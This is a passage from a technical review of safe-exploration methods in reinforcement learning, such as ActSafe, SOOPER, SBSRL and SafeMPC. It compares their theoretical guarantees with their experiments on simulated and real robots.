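Vignola and colleagues call the formula a conservative worst-case bound and report that "significantly fewer samples are sufficient" in practice. They used 30 in their Gaussian process experiments and 5 with neural networks. These numbers are too small for the proof. With 30 samples, the formula guarantees only a 12 percent chance that at least one is close, even in the favourable case with one state variable and φ = 5. With four state variables, the guaranteed chance is about one in 100 million. Without a close sample, the safety theorem doesn't apply, so the evidence that the policies are safe comes from the experiments alone.

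So few samples might work because a policy can be safe without any sample being close to the real environment, as long as at least one sample is as dangerous for that policy as the real environment or more so. If the true dynamics were a random draw from the same Gaussian process and the policy were fixed in advance, the chance that its real cost exceeded its cost in all 30 samples would be at most 1 in 31. With 5 samples, it would be at most 1 in 6. But SBSRL chooses the policy after drawing the samples, so it tends to favour policies that happen to have low cost in all of them. Scenario optimization, a method from control engineering, accounts for this choice, but its guarantee concerns dynamics drawn at random from a known distribution, whereas SBSRL's theorem covers any fixed function within the norm bound.

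Drawing new samples from the updated model in every episode could reduce M, because they would be closer to the truth than samples from the prior. The proof would then require a sample close to the truth in every episode, so the failure probabilities allowed for each episode must add up to at most δ. Vignola and colleagues suggest allowing a failure probability of $6\delta/(\pi^2(n+1)^2)$ in episode $n$. If δ = 0.05, this is about 3 in a million at episode 100. That smaller probability alone makes M only about four times larger.

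### A bonus, a constraint or a separate phase

In the table, "setting" means the quantity that controls exploration. The last two columns describe what goes wrong if the user sets it badly.

| Method | Setting | Guarantee on reward | Condition for Matérn kernels | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe, separate phase | Number of exploration episodes | Final policy within ε | $\nu>d_z$ | Safe set stays too small | Many runs without reward |
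| SOOPER, bonus | Weight on uncertainty | Cumulative regret of order $\gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$ | $\nu>3d_z$ | Agent settles for familiar policies | Almost pure exploration |
| SBSRL, constraint | Minimum uncertainty per run | Final policy within ε | $\nu>d_z$ | Agent repeats runs that teach it little | Exploration ends too early |

A bonus weight has to convert uncertainty into reward. In the delivery example, a weight of 2 gives the usual route a score of 10.6 and the unexplored aisle 10, so the robot takes the usual route. With a weight of 3, the scores are 11.4 and 12, so the robot takes the aisle. If the engineers later multiply all rewards by ten, they must also multiply the weight by ten to keep the same behaviour. SBSRL's choice of policy doesn't change when the rewards are rescaled, provided the minimum stays the same, but the minimum depends on the units of the state variables.

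Under the theoretical settings, SOOPER's weights are so large that reward hardly matters, whereas uncertainty hardly matters at first in SBSRL because its minimum is so small. With ten steps, λ = 0.1, β = 6.3, $G=1$ and ε = 1, the minimum is about 0.0008 for a whole run. If a robot's preferred route passed through ten unrelated places, the robot would have to drive it about 1.6 million times before the uncertainty fell below the minimum and the constraint forced it to try something else. Nearly all of those runs would be wasted if the route were mediocre. Vignola and colleagues therefore tune the minimum as a free parameter. With a minimum above the theoretical value, SBSRL still provides a guarantee when it stops, but only for a proportionally larger ε.

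The methods also differ in which places they can ignore. Suppose the delivery route reliably earns 8, and a storeroom can't plausibly earn more than 3. Once SOOPER's bonus for the storeroom is below 5, the robot has no reason to go there, much as GP-UCB stops pulling a poor arm. SBSRL can't stop until its uncertainty about the storeroom is also below the minimum, because its certificate covers every safe policy. ActSafe explores the storeroom for the same reason, but doesn't try to make deliveries on the way. The extra visits are a waste if the robot will only ever make this delivery, but the engineers may need the data if they plan to change the reward later.

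## Exploration without resets

ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL learn from repeated runs, with the robot returned to a starting state between runs. A drone in the air can't be reset this way, so all its data come from one continuous flight, and each measurement starts where the last one ended. The drone also needs a safe way back at every moment. SafeMDP met the same requirement, but on a grid where the result of every move was known in advance, which isn't true for the drone.

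### Planning a way back

In model predictive control (MPC), a controller uses a model to plan the next few steps, carries out the first part of the plan, and then plans again from the state it has reached. Engineers like it because the planner can directly account for limits on states and controls.

A short plan can respect every limit and still end badly, for example with the drone flying fast towards a wall just beyond the last planned step. The usual remedy is a safe terminal set, a region where a known backup controller can keep the system indefinitely. For the drone, this could be a slow hover in open air. Every plan must end in the terminal set under every plausible model. The terminal set and its backup controller replace the safe seed.

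Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, built their algorithm SafeMPC on this idea. The user supplies an approximate model of the dynamics, and a Gaussian process learns its error. SafeMPC computes an ellipsoid that contains the next state with high probability, then uses that ellipsoid to compute the next, and so on. A plan is valid only if every ellipsoid stays within the limits and the last lies inside the terminal set. If SafeMPC finds no valid plan at the next step, it continues with the previous one and hands over to the backup controller at the end. The system is therefore always in the terminal set or on a certified route to it, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ it never breaks a limit.

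The planner has to choose how many steps to look ahead. Suppose that, in one dimension, each step multiplies the half-width of the predicted range by 1.2 and adds $\beta\sigma=0.05$. The half-width is then 0.05 after one step, 0.27 after four and 0.37 after five. If the terminal set extends 0.3 to either side of its centre, a four-step plan can fit inside it but a five-step plan can't. When additional data reduce $\beta\sigma$ to 0.04, a five-step plan can fit too.

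Koller and colleagues saw this trade-off when they simulated a pendulum balanced upright. In the first test, the algorithm could restart the pendulum in any state, and it measured the most uncertain state and control from which it could plan a return. This is MVR with a return condition. With one-step plans, it could go only just outside the terminal set and soon learned little more. Four-step plans were best, and five-step plans were too cautious at first. Four-step plans also worked best in a second test, which ran for 200 steps without resets. There, the algorithm gained more information at every return-plan horizon above one if it also made a five-step plan to seek uncertainty, which shared only its first action with the return plan. The safety theorem doesn't cover these runs, because they used β = 2 instead of the proven width.

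The theorem also doesn't guarantee that SafeMPC learns enough. If the only informative region is ten steps away on the far side of the terminal set, a four-step plan never reaches it, so nothing in the controller's objective favors crossing the set. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) also combines a variance-seeking objective with a separate safety layer.

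### Keeping the model fast

A controller that runs without stopping keeps collecting data. Jagdt and colleagues simulate a pendulum at 20 steps per second, which would produce 72,000 readings in an hour. A full Gaussian process on those readings would need a matrix with more than five billion entries.

Jagdt and colleagues approximate the kernel with M sine and cosine functions, called trigonometric features. They place the possible frequencies on an evenly spaced grid and keep those with the largest weights. This leaves only M coefficients to estimate, regardless of the number of readings N.

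| Operation | Full Gaussian process | Trigonometric features |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating kernel settings | $N^3$ | $M^3$ |
| Adding one reading | $N^2$ | $M^2$ |
| Predicting at one point | $N$ | $M$ |

With 10,000 readings and 500 features, adding a reading would take about 1/400 of the time, ignoring constants.

A safety certificate also has to allow for the frequencies that the model leaves out. Jagdt and colleagues proved that these frequencies contribute at most $2B$ times the square root of their total weight to the function. With their B of 20 and the smaller of their two error targets, $5\times10^{-7}$, the omitted weights can total at most about $1.6\times10^{-16}$. The confidence interval includes this error, and β gains a term for its effect on the readings. With these changes, SafeMPC's safety proof still holds.

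Subject to SafeMPC's constraints, their controller maximizes the total σ along the plan,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{d_s}\sigma_j(s_t,a_t)$$

where T is the number of planned steps and the states are those of the nominal trajectory.

In 50 runs without resets for each amount of initial data, the approximate model collected about as much information as the full Gaussian process. In 100 runs with resets, its computing time per planning step hardly depended on the number of initial readings, so it was faster than the full process on the larger datasets. Its time varied more from run to run because the fitted kernel determined how many features it needed. However, Jagdt and colleagues kept the model fixed during the runs without resets, updating it only in those with resets, so the tests don't show how well the method learns during a single continuous run.

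The number of features also grows quickly with the number of inputs. If the model needs frequencies up to ten grid steps from zero in every direction, the pendulum's three inputs require about 4,200 features. A drone with six state variables and two controls would require about 400 million.

### Requiring every plan to be informative

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, by Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, adds the missing guarantee on learning. The agent measures the next state after every action. Let $w(s,a)=2\beta\max_j\sigma_j(s,a)$ be the width of the widest confidence interval for any state variable. From its current state in the terminal set, the agent looks for a T-step policy that meets two conditions:

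1. Under every plausible model, the policy respects the limits and ends in the terminal set.
2. Under at least one plausible model, it reaches a state and action with $w(s,a)\ge\varepsilon_d$.

The agent can use any policy that meets both conditions, so it doesn't have to find the most uncertain one. It runs the policy, updates its model and plans again from wherever it is in the terminal set. Exploration ends when no such policy exists. SBSRL sets its minimum for a whole run, whereas here a single uncertain step under one plausible model is enough.

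The agent may never reach the uncertain state, because the plausible model may be wrong. The proof shows that it learns something anyway. Suppose every state and action on the real path had a width below a smaller threshold $\varepsilon_c$. If $e_t$ is the distance between the planned and real states, it can grow only at the rate

$$e_{t+1}\le(L+L_w)\,e_t+\varepsilon_c+E.$$

Here L and $L_w$ are Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and for w when the policy chooses the actions, and E is a known limit on the noise. The real path would therefore stay near the planned one and pass close to the uncertain state. Because w changes gradually, the width on the real path would also have to be large there. The two thresholds are set so that this is a contradiction:

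$$\varepsilon_d=\varepsilon_c+L_w(\varepsilon_c+E)\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}(L+L_w)^i.$$

So every run includes at least one measurement with a width of $\varepsilon_c$ or more. The limit on summed variances from the bandit proofs then bounds the number of runs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent is safe at every step and stops after at most $n^*$ runs, where $n^*$ is the largest number with

$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}^2\gamma_{n^*}}\le\frac{8T}{\log(1+T\lambda^{-2})\,\varepsilon_c^2}.$$

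By then it has certified every policy that is safe by a margin of at least ε and is connected to the certified ones by a continuous path of policies with at least that margin. This holds apart from a few extra steps to reach the policy's starting state. The margin ε depends on the other two thresholds. As with ActSafe, the guarantee doesn't cover a safe route on the other side of the pillar.

The agent can reach informative regions on the far side of the terminal set because of an additional assumption that, under every plausible model, it can move between any two states in the set within a fixed number of steps. T must include those steps. A drone hovering in open air may meet this condition, but a plane that has to keep moving might not.

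### The price of a longer plan

With the adaptive width, the number of runs is of order $\gamma^2/\varepsilon_c^2$. This is SafeOpt's rate, so for Matérn kernels it requires only $\nu>d_z/2$, a weaker condition than ActSafe's.

However, the thresholds depend strongly on the horizon. If $L=1$ and $L_w=0.5$, the formula becomes $\varepsilon_d=1.5^T\varepsilon_c+(1.5^T-1)E$. Without noise, $\varepsilon_c$ must be 58 times smaller than $\varepsilon_d$ for ten steps and about 3,300 times smaller for twenty. Since the number of runs grows like $1/\varepsilon_c^2$, doubling the horizon from ten to twenty steps multiplies the number of runs by more than 3,000, whereas ActSafe's bound grows 64-fold. Noise also limits how accurate the model can become. With ten steps and $E=0.01$, $\varepsilon_d$ can't fall below 0.57.

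Prajapat and colleagues attribute this exponential growth to their assumptions, which rely on Lipschitz constants. Earlier work with polynomial bounds assumed Gaussian noise. ActSafe also assumes Gaussian noise, but its bound gets worse as the noise decreases, whereas less noise is better in Prajapat and colleagues' setting. The growth also disappears if the policy's feedback pulls nearby trajectories together strongly enough that $L+L_w<1$. The same $L_w$ must hold however much data the agent collects, which may be difficult to ensure because w is proportional to β and β grows.

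For the squared exponential kernel, their upper bound matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For Matérn kernels the gap is larger. The lower bound comes from a single-step problem, so it doesn't settle whether the number of samples has to grow exponentially with the horizon.

### Stopping when the task is good enough

An agent with one task doesn't need to learn all the dynamics. Prajapat and colleagues' second algorithm, SageDynX, compares the highest reward that any possibly safe policy could earn under any plausible model with the highest reward that a certified policy is sure to earn. It stops exploring when the difference is small enough.

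Suppose a delivery route is sure to earn 8.9, no plausible alternative earns more than 9.2, and the tolerance is 0.5. SageDynX stops exploring because the most it could gain, 0.3, is within the tolerance. It can stop even if it has never visited the storeroom, since the 9.2 limit includes routes through it. SBSRL would have to explore the storeroom first.

If the difference is still too large, SageDynX looks for a certified plan that meets the uncertainty threshold, preferably close to the most promising route. It replans immediately after one informative measurement, without returning to the terminal set. It always has a certified way back, but uses it only when it finds nothing informative within reach.

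Prajapat and colleagues proved that SageDynX is safe throughout and stops after at most $n^*$ model updates. Its final policy then achieves a total reward within a constant multiple of ε of the best that a connected safe policy can achieve. This result requires the dynamics inside the terminal set to be known to within $\varepsilon_c$ from the start. The reward guarantee also covers only a fixed number of steps, although the safety guarantee has no time limit.

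The simulated tests of SageDynX used a drone following a heart-shaped path and a race car. One alternative used only the initial data. Another explored first and then optimized, for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car. SageDynX had about a tenth of their cumulative regret, averaged over ten runs, and computed each control sequence for the car in about 32 milliseconds. The theorem requires plans to be safe under all plausible dynamics, but the implementation checks a finite number of random samples, as SBSRL does. Its safety therefore also depends on how closely the samples cover the true dynamics.

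### What resets make possible

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) uses uncertainty sampling in its original form, but its method needs resets. Each control is defined by a vector θ of m adjustable parameters. In each round, the algorithm chooses the θ and the time t with the largest $\sigma(\theta,t)$ among controls it has certified as safe and as likely to end where a reset is possible. It runs the chosen control Q times from a fresh start to estimate the distribution of the state at time t. It stops when the largest σ is below a threshold η.

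Each round before that adds at least $\eta^2$ to the summed variances, so the number of rounds is at most of order $\gamma_N/\eta^2$, the same rate as for MVR. Brogat-Motte and colleagues write this as

$$N\le c\,\eta^{-2/(1-\alpha)},\qquad \alpha>\frac{m+1}{m+1+2\nu},$$

where ν measures the smoothness of the system and c is a constant. If the system is smooth enough, N is at most of order $\eta^{-3}$.

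The number of rounds understates how many runs are needed, though. The proof keeps β constant by averaging away almost all the noise, which in this example requires Q, the number of runs per round, to be of order $N^3$. The total is then of order $N^4$, or $\eta^{-12}$, so halving η requires 8 times as many rounds but 4,096 times as many runs. A smoother system needs fewer runs, but a drone on a single flight can't repeat the same control from the same starting distribution.

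The safety condition can also hold even if every run is unsafe at some point, because it only requires the system to be in the safe region with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ at each moment. For example, if $\epsilon=0.1$, a different tenth of the runs could be unsafe in each of ten time intervals.

The accuracy guarantee applies only inside the certified set, and the theorem doesn't establish how large that set becomes. In a simulation with 1,000 rounds, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probability was 0.70 when the allowed failure probabilities were 0.1, and 0.002 without constraints. Brogat-Motte and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the control space the algorithm could cover.

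### Exploring when no action is certified

All these methods start with a behaviour known to be safe. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) assumes a known control barrier function $b(s)$ instead of a backup controller. This function is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a car following another, $b(s)$ is the gap between the cars minus 1.8 seconds times the following car's speed.

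The rate at which b changes, $\dot b(s,a)$, depends on the unknown dynamics. The system stays safe if

$$\dot b(s,a)\ge-\alpha(b(s)),$$

where α is now an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The value of b may fall quickly while it is high, but must stop falling when it reaches zero. A safety filter enforces this condition. It takes the action that an ordinary controller proposes and replaces it with the closest action for which the lower confidence bound on $\dot b$ is at least $-\alpha(b)+\varepsilon/2$. If the model is too uncertain, no action passes and the filter becomes infeasible.

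At that point the controller chooses the action with the highest upper confidence bound:

$$a_n=\arg\max_a\;\hat{\dot b}_{n-1}(s_n,a)+L_b\,\beta\,\lVert\sigma_{n-1}(s_n,a)\rVert.$$

Here $\hat{\dot b}$ is the model's prediction and $L_b$ is the Lipschitz constant of b. This is the GP-UCB rule applied to the actions available in the current state, with $\dot b$ as the reward. The controller holds the action for a time Δt, measures how the state changes, updates the model and tries the filter again.

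To limit the number of exploratory steps, Capone and colleagues assume that every state has some action $a^*$ with $\dot b\ge-\alpha(b)+\varepsilon$. While the filter is infeasible, all lower bounds are at most $-\alpha(b)+\varepsilon/2$. The chosen action has an upper bound at least as high as that of $a^*$, so its confidence interval is at least ε/2 wide. By the usual limit on summed variances, this can happen at most

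$$N_{\max}=\frac{32\,\beta^2L_b^2}{\varepsilon^2\log(1+\lambda^{-2})}\sum_{j=1}^{d_s}\gamma_j$$

times, with β and γ taken at $N_{\max}$ measurements.

Uncertainty sampling would satisfy the same bound. The interval for $a^*$ is at least ε/2 wide, so the widest interval is too. Optimism might still work better in practice, because it favours actions that could restore safety.

The exploratory actions themselves may be unsafe if they last too long. The proof relies on the system moving at a limited speed V, so that it can't reach the boundary before exploration ends. If $L_\alpha$ is the Lipschitz constant of α, the stated condition should read

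$$\Delta t<\frac{\varepsilon}{L_\alpha L_b V N_{\max}}.$$

This inequality appears reversed in the theorem, but the text calls for a high sampling frequency, and the argument works only with an upper limit on Δt. Even this limit may be too large by a factor of two, because the filter can let $\alpha(b)$ fall from ε to ε/2 before exploration starts, which leaves only half the distance.

The required measurement frequency is very high. With ε = 0.5, λ = 0.1, β = 6.3, a total γ of 10 and the other constants equal to 1, $N_{\max}$ is about 11,000, so the controller would have to take at least 22,000 measurements per second, or 44,000 with the smaller margin.

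Capone and colleagues used a sampling frequency of 100,000 per second in their main simulations. The cruise controller stopped needing exploratory actions after about 6 seconds and the quadrotor after about 2, and both stayed safe. They also ran 100 simulations at each of several sampling frequencies. Some runs failed at low frequencies, but the upper-confidence-bound rule failed less often than random actions. They did not test the rule that picks the most uncertain action.

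## Experiments with Gaussian processes, neural networks and robots

ActSafe's theorem requires more than $10^{16}$ episodes even in a small example. Researchers have run ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL for between ten and a few thousand episodes, and the agents usually learned their tasks within the cost budget. None of these runs meets all the conditions of a theorem, so the evidence that the methods work is empirical. The tests closest to the theory use Gaussian processes on two small simulated systems.

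### Swinging up a pole with Gaussian processes

In the pendulum task, a motor has to swing a pole upright. In the cart-pole task, a cart has to swing up a hanging pole by moving back and forth. As and colleagues assigned a cost whenever the pendulum's angular speed exceeded 6 or the cart moved more than 0.5 from the centre. ActSafe explored each system for ten episodes without a task reward. It was then given the swing-up reward and planned with the model it had learned.

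ActSafe incurred no safety cost during exploration. OPAX, which has no safety constraint, and a version of ActSafe that planned with only the mean prediction both exceeded the safety limits. However, ActSafe earned less reward on the final task than either, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism.

For each sequence of actions, the program simulated 30 trajectories, drawing every next state at random from the Gaussian process's prediction. It subtracted a large penalty if the highest cost among them exceeded the budget. This check is weaker than the one in the theorem, which considers the worst case over all plausible dynamics, because random errors partly cancel. Suppose the cart makes ten moves, each predicted with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent, the total error has a standard deviation of 0.32, and the largest of 30 draws is about 0.65 on average.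 But a real cart that moves 0.1 too far every time ends up 1.0 away from the prediction, although each move is within one standard deviation.

Vignola and colleagues ran SBSRL on the same two tasks five times, with a different random seed each time. SBSRL stayed within the limits in every episode and earned close to the best possible reward. A version that checked safety only in the mean model broke the limits on both tasks. On the cart-pole, the agent began with previously collected data, while on the pendulum it needed none.

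These runs drew a new random error at every step, as the ActSafe runs did. SBSRL's theorem requires complete functions drawn at random from the prior, so Vignola and colleagues also compared the two sampling methods, with 30 samples each. The table gives means and standard deviations over five seeds. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Sampling method | Pendulum reward | Cart-pole reward | Largest cart-pole violation |
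|---|---|---|---|
| Complete functions from the prior | −190.26 ± 1.11 | −274.78 ± 1.21 | 0 |
| Complete functions from the updated model | −195.62 ± 7.03 | −275.07 ± 1.05 | 0.0254 ± 0.0568 |
| New draw at every step | −185.46 ± 2.56 | −274.80 ± 1.21 | 0 |

The only nonzero violation has a standard deviation √5 times its mean, as would happen if one seed exceeded the limit by about 0.13 and the other four never did. On the pendulum, none of the three methods broke the limit, so the method in the theorem worked with 30 samples, far fewer than its safety proof needs.

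Vignola and colleagues also compared SBSRL on the pendulum with two versions of ActSafe, one that explored for three episodes before pursuing the reward and one that explored for five. SBSRL reached a near-optimal policy sooner than both. This partly follows from the design of the test, since ActSafe ignores the reward during its exploration episodes. The comparison shows the advantage of earning reward while learning, but not which method learned the better model. SBSRL's exploration requirement made little difference in the first episode, because the policy with the highest predicted reward already encountered enough uncertainty to meet it.

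### Replacing σ with an ensemble

Gaussian processes become too slow for large datasets and for inputs such as camera images. The larger experiments therefore use an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on similar data from different random starting weights. The networks should agree where they have seen plenty of data and differ where they have seen little. With $M$ networks predicting $f^1(s,a),\dots,f^M(s,a)$ and an average prediction $\bar f(s,a)$, their disagreement takes the place of σ:

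$$\hat\sigma^2(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\lVert f^m(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\big\rVert^2.$$

If five networks predict a robot's next position as 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, their disagreement $\hat\sigma$ is 0.14. If all five predict 1.0, $\hat\sigma$ is zero, even if the robot ends up at 1.5. For a Gaussian process, a bound on the norm of the true function limits the error to β standard deviations. No such result limits the error of an ensemble, so the safety and sample theorems do not apply.

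The neural version of ActSafe adds a multiple of $\hat\sigma$ to the predicted cost of each step, much as SOOPER does in its cost forecast. As and colleagues tuned the multiple instead of calculating it. To keep the pessimistic cost $J_c$ within the budget $d$, they used a log-barrier method, which maximizes an objective of the form

$$J(\pi)+w\log\big(d-J_c(\pi)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the total uncertainty during exploration and the task reward afterwards, and $w$ is a small weight. With a budget of 25, the logarithm is 3.0 at a cost of 5 and −2.3 at a cost of 24.9, and it falls without limit as the cost approaches 25. This steers the optimizer away from the budget before the cost reaches it. The method's guarantee requires unbiased estimates of the costs and their gradients, which a learned model does not provide.

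SOOPER's neural version keeps the switching rule and learns the reward and cost functions as well as the dynamics. SBSRL's neural version treats each of five networks as a possible environment and learns a separate cost prediction for each. It enforces the budget with an augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty according to how far the policy exceeds the budget. Vignola and colleagues call this version an "empirical heuristic" that their theorems do not cover.

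### ActSafe with camera images

Safety-Gym is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to a goal, presses a button or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. In experiments by As and colleagues, ActSafe received only camera images. The robot was allowed an average cost of up to 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so a "safe" policy could still touch hazards regularly. The policy was a neural network with 750,000 parameters, whereas earlier methods with comparable guarantees could adjust only a few parameters.

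Neural networks with random starting weights can't predict which actions are safe, so every algorithm in the comparison began with a warm-up of 200,000 steps without safety enforcement. That is only 4 percent of the 5 million training steps, but it would take almost an hour on a robot that takes 60 steps per second. As and colleagues suggest that the warm-up could take place in a controlled or supervised setting.

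After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the budget much less than three other algorithms did over ten seeds. One of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward but incurred much higher costs. With Doggo, a four-legged robot, ActSafe again kept within the budget and earned somewhat less reward than LAMBDA. As and colleagues left out the box-pushing task for Doggo because all the algorithms they compared ActSafe with had failed to solve it.

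In another experiment, a simulated humanoid had to cross a field of poles while a ready-made controller handled the walking. ActSafe broke the safety constraint much less often than OPAX and earned a similar reward.

### Finding rare rewards

The ordinary Safety-Gym tasks give the robot a small reward for every movement towards its target, so it can learn without exploring systematically. To test exploration, As and colleagues removed most of these rewards. In the new button task, for example, the robot earned nothing until it came within 0.1 of the button.

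On three such tasks, ActSafe earned much more reward than a greedy version that collected data only by pursuing the task reward. The greedy version had little to guide it until it happened to find a reward. ActSafe exceeded the budget once, on the task of reaching a goal.

As and colleagues made a more detailed comparison on a cart-pole task with rare rewards, testing ActSafe against greedy exploration, uniformly random actions and a method that added an uncertainty bonus to the reward. The agent received a reward only when the pole was upright and the cart was near the centre, and it was penalised for large actions, so an agent that had never found the reward had a reason to stand still. Only ActSafe and the bonus method learned useful policies, and ActSafe's was better. Random actions were both uninformative and unsafe.

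ActSafe learned the same task after exploring for 1 million steps, whereas OPAX had not learned the dynamics well enough by then and needed 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, the constraint confined ActSafe to a smaller region, which happened to contain the reward. The theorems compare worst cases, where a safety constraint can only increase the number of samples needed, but in a particular task it can save samples by keeping the agent away from uncertain places that don't matter.

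### SOOPER's transfer tests

A robot's real motors may be weaker, or its wheels may slip more, than in the simulator where it was trained. Wendl and colleagues reproduced this mismatch in five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. They trained a cautious prior policy under one set of dynamics, then continued training under another. For the race car, the training simulator left out the interaction between the tyres and the ground.

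All the algorithms started from the same prior policy. SAILR, like SOOPER, switches to a backup policy when an action looks dangerous. The other two, CRPO and Primal-Dual, optimize under a budget but don't guarantee safety during learning. For each run, Wendl and colleagues recorded the highest cost during training, with each cost estimated from 128 trajectories. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks over five seeds. On each task, its final reward was similar to or higher than that of every other algorithm that stayed within the budget.

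In another test, Wendl and colleagues trained a cautious prior policy on 2 million recorded steps from a Safety-Gym task instead of in a simulator, then let SOOPER improve it online. It achieved higher reward than the alternatives and stayed within the budget. SOOPER also learned a cart-pole task safely from small greyscale images, using a pretrained image encoder.

SOOPER's theorem assumes that Gaussian noise is added to the next state. To test SOOPER when this assumption fails, Wendl and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.25 to the actions, on a scale from −1 to 1. SOOPER stayed safe on all five tasks without losing much reward, even though the prior policies had been trained without this noise.

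### Trials with a real race car

SOOPER and SBSRL were both tested on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller chose a new action 60 times per second, and both the steering and the position measurements were delayed. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy at impact, so hitting a tyre faster incurred a higher cost. SBSRL's trial had a cost budget of 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres.

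| Trial | Starting point | Seeds | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | Policy from a simulator | 5 | Starting policy | About twice the reward, cost within budget |
| SOOPER | Policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps | 5 | Starting policy | Higher reward, cost within budget |
| SBSRL | Model and policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps | 3 | SBSRL with averaged cost predictions | Higher reward than the starting policy, cost within budget |

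Wendl and colleagues estimate that the 25,000 steps amount to roughly ten minutes of driving. In SBSRL's trial, the car then practised for 75 episodes per seed. The version that averaged the five cost predictions incurred higher costs than the one that required every prediction to meet the budget. This supports SBSRL's safety check on real hardware, but none of the trials compared the car's exploration with that of a greedy method.

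The reported costs are averages over seeds, so a single run could include a hard collision even if the average is within the budget. The constraint on expected cost also permits this.

### The evidence for pessimism

These methods use uncertainty both to make the agent cautious and to guide its exploration. The evidence for the first use is more consistent. In the Gaussian process tests, ActSafe and SBSRL both broke the safety limits when they planned with the mean prediction alone. Vignola and colleagues repeated this comparison with neural networks on five simulated tasks, with 25 runs per task. Averaging the networks' predictions earned about as much reward as checking every network, but only the version that checked every network stayed within the safety limit in all runs.

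Yarden As and colleagues also tested caution under changed dynamics. They trained ActSafe in one simulated environment for 300,000 steps, then changed the strength of the robot's motors or the damping of the floor. Without both pessimism and the log-barrier method, the agent sometimes exceeded the budget after the change. Pessimism also reduced the task reward in some cases.

In a separate test, ActSafe used an augmented Lagrangian instead of the log-barrier method and failed to stay within the budget throughout training, even with the warm-up data. The choice of optimizer can therefore matter as much as the uncertainty estimate. But SBSRL also uses an augmented Lagrangian and stayed safe in its tests, so a log barrier isn't always necessary.

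Wendl and colleagues varied the weight on uncertainty in SOOPER's cost forecast. On the cart-pole, raising the weight kept the cost within the budget more reliably but somewhat reduced the reward. In another test, they removed the rule that ends the networks' simulated runs at the point where the prior policy would take over. The agent then kept incurring high costs, because it never learned that its behaviour would trigger the prior policy.

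### The evidence for uncertainty sampling

The clearest evidence that uncertainty improves exploration comes from ActSafe's tasks with rare rewards, where greedy and random exploration failed. Uncertainty matters less when rewards guide the agent at every step. Wendl and colleagues varied the weight of SOOPER's exploration bonus on the cart-pole and found that an intermediate weight gave the lowest cumulative regret. With a small weight, the agent failed to expand its safe region, and with a large one it spent too long exploring. The choice of weight mattered less as the number of episodes grew.

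Vignola and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied SBSRL's minimum uncertainty on the two Gaussian process tasks. If the minimum was too high, no safe policy could meet it after a few episodes, so SBSRL dropped the requirement and behaved almost as if it had none. A very low minimum slowed learning. Their tests of the neural version varied the safety check and the number of networks, so they don't show whether the exploration requirement helps that version.

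A good prior policy can matter more than an exploration bonus. Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal in a Safety-Gym task and gave SOOPER a prior policy trained on the larger goal. SOOPER learned the new task when its exploring policy also started from this prior. When the exploring policy started from scratch and the prior served only as a backup, SOOPER failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, despite its exploration bonus.

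Several years earlier, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) had used ensemble disagreement for safe exploration in *Look Before You Leap*. They rewarded the agent for visiting states where four networks disagreed, but reduced this reward according to how dangerous a second ensemble, trained on human judgements, predicted each state to be. At the simplest setting for this reduction, for example, a predicted catastrophe probability of 0.9 left at most a tenth of the exploration reward.

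In simulation, Xu and colleagues' agent learned to steer a puck around an obstacle faster than HIRL, an earlier method that also learned from human judgements. They credit active exploration, but their agent also received a penalty that increased gradually near danger, while HIRL's agent received one only when the system blocked an action. They note in their appendix that the gradual penalty can speed up learning when rewards are rare, so this test can't isolate the effect of uncertainty.

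### Does disagreement track error?

If an uncertainty estimate is calibrated, errors larger than two standard deviations occur about as often as the model predicts. Wendl and colleagues report that ensembles gave reliable estimates in practice, but measuring reward and cost tests calibration only indirectly. A policy can stay safe even with a wrong $\hat\sigma$ if the prior is cautious or the task tolerates errors.

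The scale of $\hat\sigma$ matters less than how it ranks situations. If an ensemble underestimates every error by half, doubling the weight on uncertainty corrects this, but no weight can correct an ensemble that assigns its lowest uncertainty to its worst predictions. Correcting the scale still takes some care on a real robot, because the user may discover that the weight was too low only after an unsafe run.

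In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) examined the recurrent state space model, the type of network that ActSafe uses for camera images. The model compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how it will change. They trained such models on four simulated control tasks, with five seeds each, and measured the disagreement among five additional networks that predicted the next latent state.

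Disagreement between the networks was a good measure of uncertainty about a single step, but it did not reliably indicate the total error over predictions of up to 50 steps. The predicted trajectory tended to drift back towards familiar latent states, where the networks agreed, while the real robot went elsewhere. The estimated uncertainty could therefore fall as the error grew. If the familiar states had high rewards, the model also predicted too much reward.

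This did not happen with the ensemble they used for comparison, which predicted positions and speeds directly. When it started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty rose. Most tests of SOOPER and SBSRL use models of this kind, so the finding applies more directly to ActSafe's camera-based version. Berger and colleagues caution that their plots of the drift towards familiar states are qualitative.

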